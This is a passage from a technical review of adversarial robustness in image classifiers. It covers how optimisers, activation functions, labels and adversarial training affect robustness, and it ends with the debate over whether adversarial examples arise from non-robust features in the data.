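| Gradient descent | (3, 1, …, 1) | 1.06 | 10.4 | 36 |
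| Sign descent | (1, 1, …, 1) | 1.02 | 10.2 | 103 |

All three runs use the same data, loss, model and starting point, and all drive the loss to zero. Coordinate descent nearly triples the $\ell_\infty$ radius but removes most of the robustness to the other two attacks.

Faghri and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic data with more dimensions than examples, and the gaps between optimisers widened as the ratio of dimensions to examples rose. They also showed that the optimiser's effect depends on how the weights produce the function. A two-layer convolutional network without nonlinear units can compute the same linear functions as a single layer, but gradient descent on it finds the classifier most robust to input changes whose largest Fourier coefficient (the strength of their strongest frequency) is limited.

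These guarantees cover only the training points, and they require data that a linear classifier can separate. They also rely on a direct pairing between weights and input coordinates, which a deep network lacks. Keeping a deep network's weights small in some norm doesn't keep its response to input changes small in the matching norm, as Frei and colleagues showed with clustered data.

### Gradient descent and Adam on deep networks

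Practitioners often train deep networks with Adam or RMSProp, two adaptive methods that divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights with small gradients still get sizeable updates. Without the memory of past gradients, both methods reduce to sign descent.

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared adaptive gradient methods with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. On each of seven image datasets, they trained three networks per method from different random starts, with the same architecture, data and loss. They switched off weight decay, a form of $\ell_2$ regularisation. They tested robustness with a collection of attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed for reliable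 evaluation. The table gives some of the $\ell_\infty$ results as clean accuracy/robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Budget | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.7 / 31.5 | 99.1 / 8.8 | 98.9 / 7.3 |
| SVHN | 2/255 | 96.1 / 49.8 | 96.5 / 47.5 | 96.4 / 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 90.2 / 21.3 | 90.7 / 13.9 | 90.5 / 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 90.2 / 0.9 | 90.7 / 0.2 | 90.5 / 0.3 |
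| Imagenette | 2/255 | 89.4 / 14.3 | 89.8 / 6.2 | 89.8 / 6.2 |
| Caltech101 | 2/255 | 70.8 / 27.9 | 72.3 / 22.0 | 73.8 / 1.9 |

SGD produced the most robust networks in nearly every test, with slightly lower clean accuracy in most tests. This is consistent with *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), which proved that, for a constructed learning problem, the SGD solution is more robust than the adaptive one to both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

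Ma and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by validation accuracy, which led to an initial rate of 0.2 for SGD and 0.0002 for Adam on CIFAR-10. Equal rates would make little sense because the two methods scale their steps so differently, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the update rule from the effect of step size. Adaptivity also can't be the whole explanation, because on Caltech101 the gap between Adam and RMSProp, which are both adaptive, is much larger than the gap between Adam and SGD.

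Ma and colleagues trace the difference to frequencies in the images that are irrelevant to the task. Removing more than half of the frequency components from the training images barely reduced accuracy on the original test images, so the clean loss hardly constrains how a network uses those components. Gradient descent on a linear model does not change a weight if the data have no component in its direction, as in the subspace experiments of Melamed and colleagues. Sign descent can change that weight, because the sign of a sum of inputs usually points partly outside the space the inputs occupy.

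In a linear regression example with three frequencies, one of which never occurs in the data, the weight on the missing frequency started at 0.02. It stayed there under gradient descent but grew to about 4.3 under sign descent, while the two useful weights approached their correct values of 5 and 10. The extra weight raised the squared error under attack by about 15%. This modest effect depends on the weight starting close to zero, because gradient descent would also preserve a large initial weight.

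In the deep networks, random noise confined to the lowest frequencies lowered accuracy about equally for all three training methods. Noise at higher frequencies lowered it more for the adaptive methods, as the explanation predicts. On Imagenette, strong noise across all frequencies reduced accuracy to 67% for the SGD networks and 29% for the Adam networks, a much wider gap than any attack produced on that dataset. The irrelevant frequencies may therefore explain sensitivity to noise better than they explain adversarial examples.

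### A different activation function

On clustered data, ReLU units trained from small weights learn the average of a class's clusters, and the robust radius shrinks as the number of clusters grows. Min and Vidal changed the activation function to prevent this. Their polynomial ReLU replaces a unit's output with

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

which is the ordinary ReLU when $p=1$. For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$. A larger $p$ therefore suppresses units that point only roughly towards the input.

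The power matters because the attack on averaged features works by adding up many small changes. Suppose there are 100 orthogonal clusters with centres of length 1, 50 in each class, and a network with one unit per cluster. An adversary who spreads a perturbation of length 0.707 over the 50 opposing centres raises each opposing unit's input by 0.1. With ordinary ReLU, the opposing outputs add up to 5, which outweighs the correct unit's output of 1. With $p=2$ they add up to 0.5, and with $p=3$ to 0.05. Min and Vidal proved the radius of about $\sqrt2/2$ mentioned earlier for this classifier with any $p\ge2$.

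Training also has to find this classifier. A polynomial ReLU network could still represent the averaging boundary, since raising both classes' totals to the same power doesn't change which is larger. Its preference for single clusters comes from the early phase of training, when the weights are tiny and the units mainly turn. Each positive unit then turns towards

$$\sum_{k\,\text{on}} y_k\,x_k\;p\cos^{p-1}(x_k,w),$$

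where the sum runs over the examples that switch the unit on. Suppose the unit's cosines with two clusters of its own class are 0.6 and 0.3. With $p=1$ both clusters pull equally, so the unit drifts towards their average. With $p=2$ the pulls are in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as the cosines, and the balance doesn't change. With $p=3$ the ratio is 4 to 1, so the unit turns towards the closer cluster, which then pulls even harder.

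Min and Vidal proved a version of this for $p\ge3$, for training sets that consist of the exact cluster centres. Positive units that start some way from the class average never get closer to it during this phase, and a unit already close to one of its class's centres stays close. They only conjectured what happens by the end of training. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow with polynomial ReLU finds classifiers on clustered data whose guaranteed radius doesn't shrink as the number of clusters grows. The proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds such a classifier in a practical number of steps.

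The experiments fit the theory well on synthetic data. Min and Vidal trained networks of 2,000 units on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. With $p=1$ the main units aligned with the two class averages. With $p=3$ they aligned with the ten cluster centres, and the network was much more robust.

Min and Vidal trained a 500-unit network on MNIST to tell odd digits from even ones, using Adam and standard starting weights. Networks with larger $p$ withstood a strong $\ell_\infty$ attack better, and those with $p>1$ were slightly more accurate on clean digits. The theory doesn't fully explain the gain in robustness, because the units did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal suggest that the units still learned more varied patterns within each class. They saw a similar gain when they trained a two-layer network on features from a deep network already trained on ImageNet, though that experiment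 changed only the final layers.

All these comparisons keep the data and the loss the same, but changing the activation function changes both the functions a network can compute and the path of training. The comparisons show that the outcome for ReLU isn't a general law of gradient descent, but they don't show that a better algorithm would make a ReLU network robust.

### Labels for the clusters

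Averaging happens partly because clusters in the same class share a label. Li and colleagues therefore labeled each example with its cluster number and trained a two-layer ReLU network with $k$ outputs, one per cluster. They converted the outputs to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. To recover the two-class answer, they compared the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative ones.

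They proved that gradient descent now aligns every unit with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class classifier withstands attacks of length proportional to $\sqrt d$, the best possible order, compared with $\sqrt{d/k}$ for averaging. The proof keeps the earlier assumptions about orthogonal clusters, very small starting weights and very high dimension. It also allows for many more steps, at least of order $k^8/\eta$ instead of $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Like the power in polynomial ReLU, softmax lets the largest output dominate, so a small rise in many wrong outputs has little effect.

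Cluster labels alone don't guarantee this result. Li and colleagues constructed another network in which each cluster's unit has weights equal to that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. It labels clean examples almost perfectly and has a loss close to zero, because the correct output is still clearly the largest. But shifting an input away from one class and towards the other moves all the outputs together. With 100 clusters whose centres have length 100, a perturbation of about 20 is enough to change the two-class answer, whereas the ideal radius is 70.7. Gradient descent doesn't find this network, so its implicit bias favours robustness here.

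This intervention kept the inputs and the algorithm the same but changed the labels, the loss and the output layer. The extra labels contain information that the two-class task left out, so the result shows that the original clean objective partly caused the vulnerability.

Ten labels also gave more robustness than two in the deep networks that Li and colleagues trained on images. However, they got a two-class answer by adding the five positive outputs and subtracting the five negative ones, without softmax, which loses much of the benefit in the idealised model. With ten noiseless clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the averaging network fails at a distance of 17.5 and a network with one unit per cluster and summed outputs fails at 22.6, while the best possible distance is 39.2. The gain on images may therefore have a different cause from the one in the theorem.

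Standard training on CIFAR-10 photographs already uses all ten class labels, and the networks are still extremely fragile. Finer labels, such as breeds of dog or parts of objects, might help more, but the ten-class experiments don't test that.

### Training one layer at a time

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, replaced the usual procedure, in which one error signal adjusts every layer, with separate training for each layer. They train the first hidden layer, freeze it, and move on to the next. Each layer has its own loss,

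$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right|+\beta\,L_{\text{class}},$$

where $d_F$ is the total squared distance between the layer's outputs for pairs of images from different classes, and $d_B$ is the same total for pairs from the same class. The target ratio $\alpha$ is slightly above 1. The last term is a classification loss, which for the hidden layers they compute through fixed random weights.

They tested fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images that were converted to greyscale and slightly shrunk. Clean accuracy was similar to ordinary training, but accuracy under attack fell more slowly, especially when they took the classification from the deeper layers.

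The evidence is weak, because the adversarial test was the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient. A network can withstand one such step and still fail against projected gradient descent, which takes many. The loss also constrains only the distances between training images inside the network, so a layer could meet the target ratio and still react sharply to tiny changes in the input. Both the learning rule and the objective changed, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused a gain. Training the whole network at once with the same distance terms would help to separate their effects.

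### How long the robust solution takes

Sometimes ordinary gradient descent already heads for the robust classifier, and the only question is how long to wait. In the two-unit network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, the score at a point $x$ on a line is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2),$$

and the training points are 1 with label +1 and −1 with label −1. After the early steps, each unit is active at only one training point. The boundary then lies at

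$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

and the best position is 0, which gives a robust radius of 1.

Every update now adds the same amount to $w_1$ and $b_1$, so $w_1-b_1$ never changes. The other unit's updates lower $w_2$ and raise $b_2$ equally, so $w_2+b_2$ is also constant. As the two scores become equal, the numerator $b_2-b_1$ approaches half the sum of these two constants. This value depends on the random start and is almost never zero, so the boundary can approach 0 only if the denominator grows. Smorodinsky and colleagues used the exponential loss, whose gradient shrinks like $e^{-m}$ as the score $m$ rises, so the weights grow only logarithmically with the number of steps.

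For example, start with $w_1=2.8$, $w_2=-0.4$ and both biases at zero. Solving the equations for gradient flow gives the following values.

| Training time | Boundary position | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.192 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.86 |
| 10⁶ | 0.078 | 0.92 |
| 10⁹ | 0.054 | 0.95 |

Reaching a radius of 0.99 would take a time of about $10^{51}$. Smorodinsky and colleagues used a step size of 0.05 in their simulations, and at that size even the row for $10^6$ corresponds to 20 million steps.

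Finite training therefore stops at a boundary that still depends on the starting weights. But slow convergence doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile. This network never loses more than about a fifth of the best radius, whereas the earlier two-point classifier with a starting weight of 10 began with only a tenth of its best radius. The delay matters more when the starting weights push the boundary further from its best position. Smorodinsky and colleagues make the plausible but unproven argument that large networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow dynamics can arise in part of a larger network.

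Dividing the step size by the current loss makes a linear model converge much faster, because the weights keep growing at a roughly constant rate as the gradients shrink. In the earlier two-point example, this cuts the time to reach a radius of 0.9 from about a billion to about 20, with the same data, loss, classifier and starting weights. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps may overshoot in a ReLU network and switch units off permanently. Faster convergence also helps only if the limit is robust. On the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, it would bring a ReLU network to a fragile solution sooner.

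### The size of the effect on photographs

The comparison by Ma and colleagues gives the best measure of how much the choice of optimiser affects robustness to strong attacks on photographs. Interpolating between their CIFAR-10 results gives 50% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 1.12/255 for SGD, 1.02/255 for Adam and 0.95/255 for RMSProp. SGD networks therefore tolerate changes about 10% larger than Adam networks do and 18% larger than RMSProp networks do. The usual budget is 8/255, about seven times what the SGD networks tolerate by this measure. At half that budget, robust accuracy is below 1% for all three methods.

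Other training choices can matter at least as much as the optimiser. Batch normalisation is a common layer that rescales a network's internal values during training. When Ma and colleagues added it, robust accuracy with SGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 21% to 9% at a budget of 2/255, while clean accuracy rose from 90% to 92%. That drop in robust accuracy was larger than the one from switching SGD to Adam without batch normalisation. They also fine-tuned the final layers of a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three optimisers gave clean accuracy above 99% on Imagenette, but robust accuracy of about 1% at a budget of only 1/255. Adam had trained the frozen earlier layers in every case, so this result is weak evidence about the optimisers, but it does show that changing only the last layers can repair very little.

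There are no comparable figures on full-colour photographs, at the usual perturbation budget, for polynomial ReLU, cluster labels or layerwise training. These changes can determine whether training finds the robust classifier in models small enough to analyse, but nobody has shown that any of them makes an ordinary image classifier robust.

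## What does adversarial training show about the cause?

Adversarial training improves robustness far more than any change to ordinary training. It uses perturbed images instead of the original ones, and on CIFAR-10 it has raised robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget from about zero to over 70%. This is strong evidence that standard networks can represent much more robust functions, but weaker evidence that the training algorithm causes the vulnerability, because adversarial training also changes the objective.

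### The objective and the procedure

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an adversary could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(y_i f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with an attack. At each training step, they alter the images by running projected gradient descent against the current network, then update the weights as usual, using the altered images with their original labels. They have to repeat the attack throughout training because the network's weak points change. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten attack steps per update, which makes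 each update take about nine times as much computation.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the loss on each example becomes $\ell(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|)$.

### What its success implies

The two-point example shows how much the new objective can change. The clean loss didn't depend on the second weight, so gradient flow never corrected its starting value of 10. With a budget of 0.5, the loss becomes

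$$\log\left(1+e^{-(w_1-0.5\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2})}\right),$$

which falls as $w_2$ shrinks. Starting from the same weights, gradient flow now reaches a robust radius of 0.9 at a time of about 260, compared with about a billion for the clean loss. The data, the classifier, the starting point and the algorithm are all the same.

People draw a similar conclusion about deep networks, because Yang and colleagues made them much more robust on new CIFAR-10 images just by switching to adversarial training. So neither the limits of the architecture nor an inability of gradient descent to find anything better can explain why ordinary networks are so fragile.

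The success of adversarial training doesn't show that a better optimiser could do as well with the clean objective, because the robust objective adds the information that the label stays the same everywhere within the perturbation budget. The clean loss may favour fragile features, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, or it may allow an equally accurate robust solution that gradient flow doesn't find, as on the clusters of Frei and colleagues. Training on perturbed inputs could help in either case, so its success doesn't show which case photographs resemble. How much clean accuracy robust networks lose is more informative.

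### Current results and their cost

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's collection of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network in each category. The last column is an average over all the robust networks for which Bunzel found the published accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

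| Dataset and budget | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and at least one network not listed there has done better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial training to a huge collection of web images and beat the previous ImageNet record for $\ell_\infty$ attacks by 11.4 points. They trained their largest network on more than five billion images, counting repeats, and report accuracies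 of 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under $\ell_\infty$ attack.

The averages in the last column are rough, because the ordinary accuracies come from papers with different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the $\ell_\infty$ category also had extra training data, so the loss of accuracy may be larger with equal data. But the smallest loss in an exact comparison in that category was 2.2 points, and one robust ImageNet network was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The loss therefore depends a lot on how the network is trained.

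The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 classifies clean images about as accurately as people do, by Karpathy's estimate, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5% accuracy. Closing this gap may require fragile features, or robust networks may only need more data or a better architecture.

### Does the robust objective itself cost accuracy?

With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, any loss of accuracy must come from the robust objective. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, studied this case for two classes by comparing the classifier with the lowest robust risk to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest clean risk. Within any bounded region, the two classifiers' decision regions differ by a distance of at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at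 most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners.

A one-dimensional example shows how small the effect can be. Two classes have normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1, and the second class is three times as common. The Bayes boundary is at −0.549, and the most robust boundary for a perturbation budget of 0.1 is at −0.610. Moving the boundary from the first point to the second raises the clean error from 12.7% by only 0.03 percentage points, because the error is nearly flat around its minimum.

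The theorem assumes that the two class densities cross at the boundary so that one class becomes clearly more likely on each side. It also has little bearing on photographs at the usual budgets. In the smooth case, the constant is typically proportional to the number of dimensions, and in a high-dimensional space a large share of the data can lie close to a boundary. The version for finite samples requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, which for CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255 is a number with thousands of digits. So the result shows that robust training need not reduce accuracy much when the budget is small enough, but it doesn't show that 8/255 is small enough.

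### How far more data and larger networks can go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy improves with scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, using image generators of different quality. For images of a given quality, they fitted the test loss with

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

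where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain however large both became. Better synthetic images lowered it.

In 2024, a network whose training was planned with the fitted formula reached 73.7% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record, after training on 500 million images. The previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.6%, compared with the older network's 70.7%. This suggests that too little data limited robust accuracy more than too few parameters did.

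They project that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images, though this extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available at the time.

They then looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which their best network failed under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and some of the images clearly showed an object of that class.

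The invalid images, whose correct label may have changed, account for about 7 of the 26 percentage points that the network lost. The other 19 points come from images that people could still recognise.

If people recognised every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the projected ceiling. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the study had only three participants, all from the research team. The attack also targeted the network rather than people, so human accuracy under a direct attack could be lower. Still, the finding weakens the argument that human vision is robust at this budget, because 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what people see in small CIFAR-10 images. The finding doesn't explain the fragility of ordinary networks, which fail on nearly every image at half that budget.

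### What changes inside the network

Two theories explain how training on perturbed examples makes a network robust. They differ on whether ordinary training learns the right features with some impurities or learns the wrong features.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed the first theory, which they call feature purification. They assume that each input combines a few features from a large dictionary. Ordinary gradient descent gives a hidden unit a large weight on a useful feature, but the unit also accumulates tiny weights on many others.

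Suppose there are 10,000 perpendicular features of length 1, and each input contains ten of them. A unit has a weight of 1 on its own feature and a weight of 0.05, with a random sign, on every other feature. When a clean input contains the unit's feature, the unit's response is about 1, and the nine other features typically change that response by only 0.15. But the small weights together form a vector of length 5, so an adversary who moves against all of them at once can reduce the response to zero with a perturbation of length about 0.2. Without the small weights, the perturbation would need a length of 1.

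Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network on such data produces a fragile classifier, and that adversarial training removes the mixtures and makes the network robust. This requires only a small change to the weights. They also proved that simpler models, such as linear classifiers, can't withstand the same perturbations however they are trained, so in this theory robustness also depends on the function class.

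Li and Li (2025) developed the second theory in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. In their model, images consist of patches, and each class has a robust feature and a non-robust one. The robust feature, like a cat's ears, is strong but appears in few patches. The non-robust feature, like a faint texture, is about as weak as the noise but appears in most patches. A network can bring the clean loss close to zero using only the robust features or only the non-robust ones, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict.

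The choice depends on which feature the network learns faster. Li and Li train a two-layer convolutional network whose units respond to weak inputs with the cube of the input. If $A$ is a unit's alignment with a feature, each early step of gradient descent increases it by an amount proportional to

$$A^2\,(s_1^3+s_2^3+\dots),$$

where $s_1,s_2,\dots$ are the strengths of the feature in the patches that contain it. In Li and Li's simulation, the robust feature appears in one patch with strength 2, which gives a sum of 8. The non-robust feature appears in 15 patches with strength 1, which gives 15. If both alignments start at 0.01, the robust one has reached only about 0.02 by the time the non-robust one reaches 1. The network then classifies the examples correctly, the gradient fades, and the robust feature has little chance to catch up.

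Adversarial training starts the same way, because the attack has little effect while the alignments are tiny. Once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attack can erase it, because the simulation's attack budget of 1.2 exceeds the feature's strength of 1. The network then stops learning that feature. It keeps learning the robust feature, because the attack can remove at most 60% of it. Li and Li saw this switch after about 150 passes through the data. Before the switch, clean accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero.

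They proved both outcomes for sufficiently high dimension, using a one-step attack in adversarial training. The perturbation that makes the ordinary network misclassify an input replaces one class's non-robust feature with another's. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it would transfer to any other network trained in the same way.

On these data, gradient descent learns the fragile classifier even though an equally accurate robust one exists. But this result depends on the assumed feature strengths. By the formula above, increasing the robust feature's strength from 2 to 2.5 would raise its sum to 15.6, and ordinary training would then learn it slightly faster. Whether the theory explains real networks therefore depends on how the features of real images compare.

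To test this, Li and Li built altered versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each image, they searched for another image with nearly the same internal representation in an already trained network. They used an ordinary network to make the non-robust dataset and an adversarially trained one to make the robust dataset. During ordinary training, new networks became much more accurate on the non-robust dataset than on the robust one, and adversarial training shifted them towards the robust one. This agrees with the theory, but it is partly a result of the test's design, because an ordinary network should do well on images made to match another ordinary network, whatever features the two share.

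### The algorithm still matters

Many functions can fit the perturbed training examples, so implicit bias also affects the result of adversarial training. In 2024 Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked this out for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can fit all the perturbed examples, steepest descent still favours small weights in its own norm, which is $\|w\|_2$ for gradient descent and $\|w\|_1$ for coordinate descent. The attack now matters too, because the solution minimises

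$$\|w\|_{\text{algorithm}}+\lambda\,\|w\|_{\text{attack}}$$

among the weights that give every clean example a score of at least 1 after multiplication by its label. The second norm is the one that determines how far the adversary can lower the score, and $\lambda$ increases with the budget. For the largest budget at which a robust fit exists, every such algorithm reaches the same solution. For smaller budgets, the choice of algorithm makes a difference.

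In one simulation with 512 dimensions, gradient descent and coordinate descent did about equally well on new examples after ordinary training. After adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on scarce data, the gap between robust accuracy on training examples and on new ones was over 20 points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent.

Changing the architecture can have the same effect. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight of a linear classifier as $u^2-v^2$, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. Gradient descent on $u$ and $v$ then favours a small $\|w\|_1$, and in the simulations the resulting classifier was about as robust as one trained with coordinate descent. The architecture therefore affected robustness by changing which function training selected.

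These results assume infinitely small steps, but larger steps don't remove the bias for linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attack. Feng and Paudice (2026) proved in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the same direction, the one with the largest $\ell_2$ margin on the perturbed data.

One of their datasets has two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and a perturbation budget of 1/4. Ordinary training converges to the direction (2, 1), which tolerates an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.42 at the first point, while adversarial training converges to (1, 0), which tolerates 0.5. Convergence is slow because the error in the direction shrinks only like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

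The robust loss can also be hard to reduce. For any number of training steps $T$, Feng and Paudice constructed a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps stays above a fixed value for every constant step size. The data contain many coordinates so small that the attack can cancel them, and the weights on these coordinates keep changing sign. The example needs about $16T^4$ dimensions, so it is a worst case rather than a model of photographs.

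For neural networks, theory is less useful for predicting which algorithm will do best. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten 2s from 7s, using 250 images. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent's robust accuracy on new images was 4.1 percentage points higher. The two algorithms differed little when the training images were unaltered. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its advantage grew with larger perturbation budgets and fewer training examples.

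The length of training also matters. In 2020 Leslie Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, in which robust error on new images first falls and then rises while robust error on the training images keeps falling. Stopping training early avoids much of this rise. In ordinary training, networks can usually fit their training data completely and still do well on new images. In the experiment with 2s and 7s, gradient descent showed robust overfitting but sign descent did not. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that an algorithm's implicit bias may take effect late in training and either cause or reduce the overfitting. More data would probably reduce it too.

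## Do adversarial examples come from features in the data?

Li and Li's theory assumes that images contain faint patterns that predict the class but that a small change can erase. The best-known evidence for them comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they correctly learn these patterns. On this view, a network given an adversarial example is responding to a real signal that people can't see and that the adversary has changed, rather than malfunctioning.

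### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, they measure

$$\text{usefulness}=\mathbb E\left[y\,f(x)\right],\qquad \text{robust usefulness}=\mathbb E\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\right].$$

A robust feature keeps a positive value under attack. A useful, non-robust feature has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness.

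For example, suppose the first coordinate of an input averages +2 or −2, depending on the class, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the second averages +0.05 or −0.05, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The first has a usefulness of 0.89 and the second 0.98. An attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 reduces these values to 0.85 and −0.98. The most accurate linear classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 500. It misclassifies about one input in 28 million, but its robust radius at the centre of a class is 0.058. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a radius of 2 there and misclassifies 2.3% of inputs.

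Ilyas and colleagues proved that, on Gaussian data of this kind, robust training with a small perturbation budget learns the true class means but overestimates the variances, which reduces the weight on coordinates like the second. The weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are also useful and non-robust.

The definition is very broad. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. In one of them, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one can give a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. The fragile classifier in the two-point example is such a mixture, since its score is $x_1+10x_2$ and $x_2$ carries no information about the label. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) called the definition vacuous because every data distribution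 has non-robust features in this sense. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends on the experiments.

### Training on robustified images

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. As Li and Li later did, they replaced each training image with one that has nearly the same internal representation in an adversarially trained network, and kept the label. They made each new image by adjusting the pixels of a random training image, so any patterns that the adversarially trained network doesn't use should be unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

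| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Matched to a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Matched to an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images matched to an ordinary network, and it gained no robustness. They got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the images, so the images don't simply encode one network's weights.

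The experiment changed only the images, so it rules out any claim that gradient descent or a particular architecture produces fragile networks regardless of the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) drew this conclusion in their reply to the comments in *Discussion and Author Responses*. The result doesn't contradict the theorems about gradient flow on clusters, which apply only to data of a certain shape. The robustified images were made using an adversarially trained network, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could find the robust features without adversarial training.

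The gain mostly disappears at larger budgets. When Jennifer Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the network trained on robustified images had 42% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, it had 2%, compared with 62% for the adversarially trained network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found similarly limited robustness using AutoAttack, such as 12% accuracy at 4/255. They concluded that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability.

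Crawford and colleagues propose instead that the new network learned non-robust features from the robustified images. At 8/255, about 90% of the successful attacks on it also noticeably changed the average output of four other networks trained the same way. Robustified images could still contain non-robust features if robust features are built from fragile parts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests, for instance, that a network may respond to a small but highly predictive part of an animal, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an adversary can alter more easily than the whole animal. Either a robust or a fragile classifier could then be learned from the same images, and ordinary training would still determine which.

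### Learning from images with the wrong labels

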